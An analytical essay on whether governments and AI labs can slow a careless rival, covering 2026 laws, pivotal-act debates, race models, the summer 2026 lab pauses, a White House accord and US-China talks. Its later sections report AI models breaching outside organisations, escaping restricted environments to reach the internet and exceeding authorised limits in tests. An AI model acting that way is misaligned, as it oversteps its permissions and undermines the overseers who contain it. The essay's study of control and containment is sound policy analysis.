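California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers more of what labs do internally, because large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match the weakest model covered in January 2026 with a third of the computation by January 2027, and the new model would fall outside the law. New York's RAISE Act similarly relies on safety plans and incident reports. An incident report is useful only if somebody survives to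 read it and has the power to respond, and the careless rival's report might reach officials after the model had escaped.

The federal government briefly went further than the states. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a president can revoke any executive order just as quickly.

China is the only country in the table that requires official clearance before release. Its 2023 rules cover services offered to the public that could influence opinion. They mainly control the content AI generates, and they don't apply to systems that developers keep from the Chinese public. But Chinese officials don't always need a specific rule to intervene. In November 2020, they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company and one of the country's largest firms, two days before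 trading was due to start. They could probably stop an AI lab just as quickly if they wanted to.

None of these laws requires developers to get approval before a training run, which is the most important step to control if a finished model can't be recalled. Governments might use emergency powers instead, but officials would have to decide that those powers covered AI, and a court might disagree. The rival's training run would continue in the meantime.

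### Would governments act?

In their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether governments would see the danger coming. Ngo expected AI to have large economic effects before it became dangerous, which would give politicians a reason to take it seriously. Yudkowsky thought AI could end the world before it had changed the economy much, and he doubted that governments would respond sensibly even if they noticed the danger, whatever powers they had.

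Ngo and Yudkowsky can both find support in the laws above. Lawmakers in several places have passed rules for advanced AI before anyone has built a dangerous system, as Ngo would have hoped. But none of the rules could reliably stop one, and Yudkowsky could say he expected this.

Some warning events have changed policy quickly. Within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress had passed and the president had signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, countries took until September to adopt a treaty requiring them to notify one another of such accidents. Scher and Thiergart's plans assume political will like America's after 11 September, but worldwide. They also need rivals to let inspectors in, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites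 despite deep distrust.

Other warnings led to slow or weak responses. Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991, but the IAEA did not approve stronger inspection rules until 1997. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments still have no international ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Countries agreed quickly on the notification treaty after Chernobyl, partly because it required so little of them. A halt to AI development would require far more, and each country would worry that its rivals were cheating.

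Some people oppose a strong regime even if governments would accept it. A commenter under the essay on regulation argued that preventing AGI permanently would require a state more stable than any in history, with surveillance powers that its leaders would be tempted to abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might give control of it to one to ten people. Their answer is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but the commenter's worry weighs more if it is far away, because the surveillance would begin now and last a long time.

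Even a fast political response would need a chip registry and trained inspectors already in place. If a frightening incident happened on the first day of a four-month interval and lawmakers acted as quickly as they did in 2001, they would have a law after 45 days, leaving about 75 days to use it. If officials still had to build the registry, which might take most of a year, the rival would finish first. With the registry and inspectors ready, they might find the rival in time.

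Barnett therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips and sharing information now, even if they never decide to stop AI development. He expects these steps to cost relatively little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause on its own would give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while an agreement between the two countries might give a couple of years, even without global enforcement. In the earlier illustration, the leading lab needed 7.7 extra months to finish its alignment work and turn it into protection. By these estimates, a pause by America alone would be too short, but an agreement with China would give more than enough time.

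## Can many partial measures do the work of one pivotal act?

None of the measures discussed so far would reliably stop every careless rival. In 2022 Andrew Critch argued that no single measure has to, because many people and institutions can each do part of the job. His critics doubted that these efforts would be enough, even combined. In 2026 AI companies and governments tried several partial measures, including pauses in training, a voluntary accord and talks between the United States and China, so we can now examine whether any of them slowed a rival down.

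### The argument for shutting everyone else down

By April 2022, Critch had heard dozens of people say that the first lab with a safe AGI should use it to shut down the others. At least a dozen insisted, when he pressed them, that they weren't joking. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he set out their argument in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
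2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to find and destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch agrees that AGI is this dangerous and that somebody has to stop unsafe projects, but he denies that the first lab has to do it alone. Before it reaches AGI, the lab will probably develop AI with surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and who can then help regulate everyone.

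He calls the argument fallacious, but its defenders could repair it by adding the premise that no outside body will act in time. A commenter made roughly this point, arguing that most organisations don't worry about extinction from AI, so saying "this is the UN's job" doesn't help somebody who can't persuade the UN. The underlying disagreement is about how outsiders respond to evidence.

Critch also argues that a lab does harm merely by planning to shut down its rivals, for example by hacking them to destroy their data, sending out tiny robots to wreck chips, or threatening them until they stop. Such a lab would need staff who were willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions wouldn't want to work with it, and as it grew, its employees would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If the lab built a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone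 could stop them.

Employees also change jobs, so rivals would probably hear about the plan. They would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and hurry to build AGI first. A lab that planned a pivotal act to make the world safer could therefore make its competitors more reckless years before it was able to act.

Critch does want somebody to develop tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. People might need them if an AGI escaped onto the internet. He objects only to AGI labs planning to build them.

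An AI far short of AGI could supply the demonstrations that Critch wants, so his plan needs much less capability than burning all GPUs does, but more cooperation. One commenter described this as a trade-off between technical ability and political power. Unlimited amounts of either would make the other unnecessary, but any realistic plan needs some of both, and needs more of one when it has less of the other.

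### One outcome, many actors

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed a pivotal process instead. He imagined an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters can shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it.

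Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, and takes it as a reason not to want any single actor to attempt a pivotal act alone. He argues that a shared process can change the world a piece at a time, without alarming everyone as a lab with a secret plan would. It also spares a company from hiring people who are willing to break the law for the greater good, and who might steal a copy of the AI to use against their employer. Critch doesn't predict that such a process will succeed, but he considers it safer and more practical than relying on one lab.

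Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank that such things are scary. Nobody can tell whether a vague proposal is as gentle as it sounds until somebody fills in the details.

Other commenters found problems with the immune system too. One thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still need an explosive warhead, so a false alarm would mean launching something like a missile, possibly into Russia or China. Another doubted the detector could be secure. Engineers can make a simple machine with fixed functions very hard to hack, but a machine that recognises rogue AIs would have to process complicated data and accept regular updates, which would give a capable AI ways to hack it.

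These are good objections to Critch's example. But they would apply equally if one lab built the emitters, so they don't show that dividing the work among many actors is a mistake. Yudkowsky is right, though, that sharing the work doesn't make the outcome less coercive. If a country refuses to take part, somebody still has to force it, persuade it or leave it alone.

### Do small steps add up?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but thought Critch was wrong to discourage people from discussing pivotal acts. He argued that if there is even a 10% chance that somebody will have to perform one, making the subject shameful would leave humanity unprepared. He also denied that pivotal acts have to be destructive. His preferred example was a variant of Arbital's uploads, in which thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers would watch AGI projects around the world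 and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. This variant is gentler than burning GPUs but no weaker than Arbital's version.

Bensinger distinguished two senses of "safer", since a cautious choice may be less likely to cause a disaster yet more likely to be followed by one. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a careful lab that waits for many institutions to agree is less likely to be the one that destroys the world. But Bensinger expected an AGI to destroy it within a few years of somebody working out how to build one, unless a pivotal act or process finished first. He also expected careful labs to be slower than careless ones even without this wait, so he was reluctant to add any step that alignment didn't require.

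Bensinger's main opponent in the comments thought this picture had too many sudden jumps, and that safety could come from a gradual change of direction, with no step that anyone would recognise as decisive at the time. Bensinger replied that AGI is an invention, and inventions go from not working to working. He thought that if anything saved the future, there was about a 2–5% chance it would be a pivotal process. His opponent gave about the same odds to a planned pivotal act.

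Critics also said that the term "pivotal act" draws an artificial line between actions that count and actions that don't, which encourages people to look for something heroic. One of them pointed out that most safety in a nuclear power plant comes from many layers of protection. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl accident by storming the control room and shutting the plant down properly, but nobody designs plants to rely on that. Bensinger answered that a rule of thumb about complex systems can't show whether a particular case is an exception. Another participant defended the term because it forces people to ask how the period of greatest danger ends. Many vague plans sound helpful but might not end it even if people carried out all of them.

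The power plant comparison is weak in one respect. A plant's operators want it to be safe, and its safety layers surround a single site. The layers that AI developers build for themselves don't cover a careless developer who builds none.

The critics' example of a measure that the term excludes is a process with an 80% chance of making 20% of developers a year take safety seriously. Suppose that each year it has an 80% chance of working on 20% of the developers who are still careless. If there were 20 of them at the start, about eight would be left on average after five years. That is real progress, but one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

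Measures that delay rivals can add up better if they cover everybody. Suppose a careless American lab will deploy a dangerous system in four months and a careless Chinese lab in seven. If one measure delays American labs by three months and another delays Chinese labs by three, the first deployment moves from month four to month seven. But if a careless group that neither measure covers would deploy one in five months, the two measures gain only one month. Many partial measures can replace a pivotal act only if every careless rival is subject to at least one of them.

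### Why each lab finds it costly to slow down

Critch predicted that hostility between labs would make them take more risks. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already presented a simple mathematical model of this.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

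Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so safety (*s*) falls with more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*). If this formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

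When all teams know each other's capabilities, the best team's lead over the second-best, Δ, matters most. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up would have to set its own at *s* − Δ to win. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader takes 10% of full precautions.

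The table shows the probability of a disaster, calculated with the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues. It covers the case *μ* = 1, where the largest possible difference in capability is worth as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
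| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The model supports Critch's worry. If two teams that know nothing about each other's progress go from moderate to full enmity, perhaps because one has announced a plan to destroy the other's chips, the risk rises from zero to 50%. Merging teams and building trust both reduce the risk.

Openness about capabilities may make a race more dangerous. In the model, ignorance of capabilities is always safest, because a team takes the greatest risks when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. AI labs today are close to the model's case in which every team knows every team's capability, since benchmark scores are public. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreements.

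The model simplifies by assuming that the first AI determines the outcome, the teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, and nobody can stop halfway. A careless rival in the real world may not believe in the danger at all, in which case it will take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, that developers will race however bad the catastrophe might be. Suppose, for illustration, that whoever deploys first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that would hurt both developers equally. A developer that expects its rival to deploy faces that risk whether or not it deploys itself. Its choice changes only who gets the prize, so it deploys. This reasoning fails if its restraint would lead the rival to wait too, because then neither faces the risk. An agreement that each side can check could therefore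 change a developer's decision even if its opinion of the danger stayed the same.

### A promise that depends on being ahead

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise when it replaced its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

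This is close to what the leader does in the race model, where safety is Δ/*e* and a lab with no lead takes no precautions. In practice the condition would rarely be met, because the median lead since early 2024 has lasted only about seven weeks.

An economist's model gives some support to Anthropic's reasoning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs devote half their computing power to making AI more capable, finish in 18 months, and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one rule bound all three and maximised their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6%.

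If only one lab followed the rule, its rivals would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what would be achieved if every lab followed the rule. A lab that paused alone would reduce the risk modestly and probably lose the race.

Gan attributes the difference to incentives, since a lab that speeds up improves its odds of winning the commercial prize but bears only part of the danger it adds. In his model, a racing lab will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard 33 times as much as the joint rule would require.

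His figures illustrate the incentives, but they aren't forecasts of how long a slowdown would last or what it would achieve. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he fitted the model so that labs would race at the assumed speed. When he starts from a risk of 25% instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%. The rule also nearly halts research, cutting it to 0.06% of a lab's computing power.

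### Three pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, though neither had promised to. OpenAI went first. By its own account, immediately after the Hugging Face hack it stopped letting its most advanced models execute code on research computers. It then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two triggers, the hack and early evidence of the Astra model's hacking ability.

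Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued other research and work on customer products during the pause. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that by late August, OpenAI had restarted some smaller training runs but was still holding back its largest planned one. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and began rolling out Astra six days later.

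Anthropic's pause followed its July disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and briefly reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October.

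| Pause | Length | Trigger | What continued | Rival releases in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Two weeks for models it meant to release; until 28 August for the largest run | Hugging Face hack; evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6, a DeepSeek test model |
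| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Followed breaches by its own models | Training in less risky environments | Muse Glimmer and Grok 4.6, both in August |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Work on less capable models | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |

Rivals kept releasing models throughout the pauses. Companies prepare releases long in advance, so these launches don't prove that anyone sped up to take advantage, but they also give no sign that anyone slowed down to match. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses probably overlapped, which is the nearest the two came to stopping together, while Meta, xAI and DeepSeek carried on.

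Even a short pause uses up a significant part of a lead of a few weeks. Two weeks is more than a quarter of the median seven-week lead, and 11 days is over a fifth. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Those standards slowed OpenAI itself, whereas a leading lab that needs time for alignment has to delay its rivals.

### What the labs did with the time

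A pause could still have been useful if the lab had used it to work on alignment. OpenAI mostly worked on security. In the summer it hardened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and expanded its monitoring. It also used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment" while its largest was on hold, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason, which is closer to alignment research. OpenAI hasn't published results showing how much either effort achieved.

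OpenAI spent almost all of the September pause on containment. It had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, and some reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, and NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that it also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several more vulnerabilities.

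This work matters because it shows developers what their agents can reach. But it makes current models easier to contain without making the next ones better aligned. By the earlier accounting, the pauses hardly reduced the work remaining and added nothing to the interval.

### Stopping before anything goes wrong

All three pauses followed incidents, which is a weakness if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that nobody survives. A lab can respond to an incident only if it notices the incident and is still in control afterwards. To pause before an incident, a lab needs an earlier warning sign, such as a score on a hacking test, and a rule for what to do when that sign appears.

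OpenAI's summer pause was partly of this kind. The company told Axios that the new measures were part of a tightening of standards as models improved, not simply a reaction to the hack, and the evidence about Astra came from assessing a model it hadn't yet released. But the hack and the evidence arrived within weeks of each other, so it is hard to know whether either would have been enough on its own.

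A clearer example came in late September, when OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision, and Reuters carried the news in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The test results held up the product before it caused any harm outside the company. But OpenAI could still study or use the model internally, so holding back the release wouldn't protect people from a system that was dangerous inside the lab.

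Anthropic's old promise set a rule in advance for pausing, but the company dropped it in February, months before the incidents. The pauses that followed were voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI could end them whenever they chose, so each could also decide for itself when its safeguards had become good enough.

### A call for everyone to slow down

On 12 September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should slow down together. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call.

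Four years earlier, Critch had hoped that labs would ask for help instead of planning to defeat one another, and three of the best-known AI executives had now done roughly that. But the part of the proposal that would slow anybody down needs an agreement, and they didn't announce one. Ten days after Amodei's post, and two days into OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. This was consistent with his argument that everyone should slow down together, but it also shows that the call changed little by itself.

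Outside evaluators could make an agreement easier by checking that each lab keeps to it. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which has many redactions, suggests that such access is promising but limited.

Any agreement among companies would also need help from the government, because competitors who agree to restrain their research may be breaking antitrust law. Gan notes that American guidance calls for judging some joint standards case by case, and argues that officials could treat safety standards and limits on research speed differently from price agreements. The American government was not eager to slow the industry. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that President Trump dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said the country could not let China take the lead.

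### The White House accord

The government instead got the companies to promise more oversight. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

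- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the results.

The accord has no penalties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

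Little of it had taken effect by early December. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by then too. The companies also promised to announce by the end of December how they will introduce technical controls to keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done that summer.

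The accord doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord's audits could lead labs to spend more on safety. Gan estimates that if all three labs in his model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would also race harder, but the risk would still fall from 75% to about 54%.

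That estimate may be too pessimistic about audits. In the calculation, labs respond to the extra safety work by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which leaves none for customers. A company that depends on revenue couldn't do this, so more of the benefit might remain. Even a fall from 75% to 54% would be very valuable if the numbers were right. But the model assumes that every developer in the race does more safety work, and an audit finds problems only in the companies that agree to it.

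The accord's signatories include the developers of the leading American models and the main supplier of chips, but not Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Amazon, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models. If the first careless actor is someone running a downloaded model, the accord wouldn't reach them. It would help only if that actor were the leader or a signatory just behind.

Nvidia's signature could eventually matter more than the audits, since chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. But the accord calls for Nvidia to oversee its own models and doesn't call for it to report who buys its chips.

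### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between American companies has less effect if Chinese developers continue at full speed. On 25 September, after Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned their next exchange for no later than November.

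If an AI escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation through the channel might keep China from treating the attack as deliberate. The channel could also help each government learn from the other's accidents. But like the notification treaty after Chernobyl, it leaves each side free to carry on as before.

Talks may also reduce the hostility that makes racing dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, leave less time for alignment, and encourage secrecy that hinders public debate. The earlier race model suggests that the two sides should be careful about what they share. Sharing incident reports and safety methods would build trust without revealing how close either government is to overtaking the other, whereas detailed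 reports on capabilities could show a government that it is narrowly behind and make it more willing to cut corners.

A binding limit on speed would require both sides to reveal some of that information anyway, because neither would slow down without evidence that the other had. MIRI's draft treaty would provide that evidence by putting inspectors from both countries at large training sites. The dialogue only commits the two governments to keep talking.
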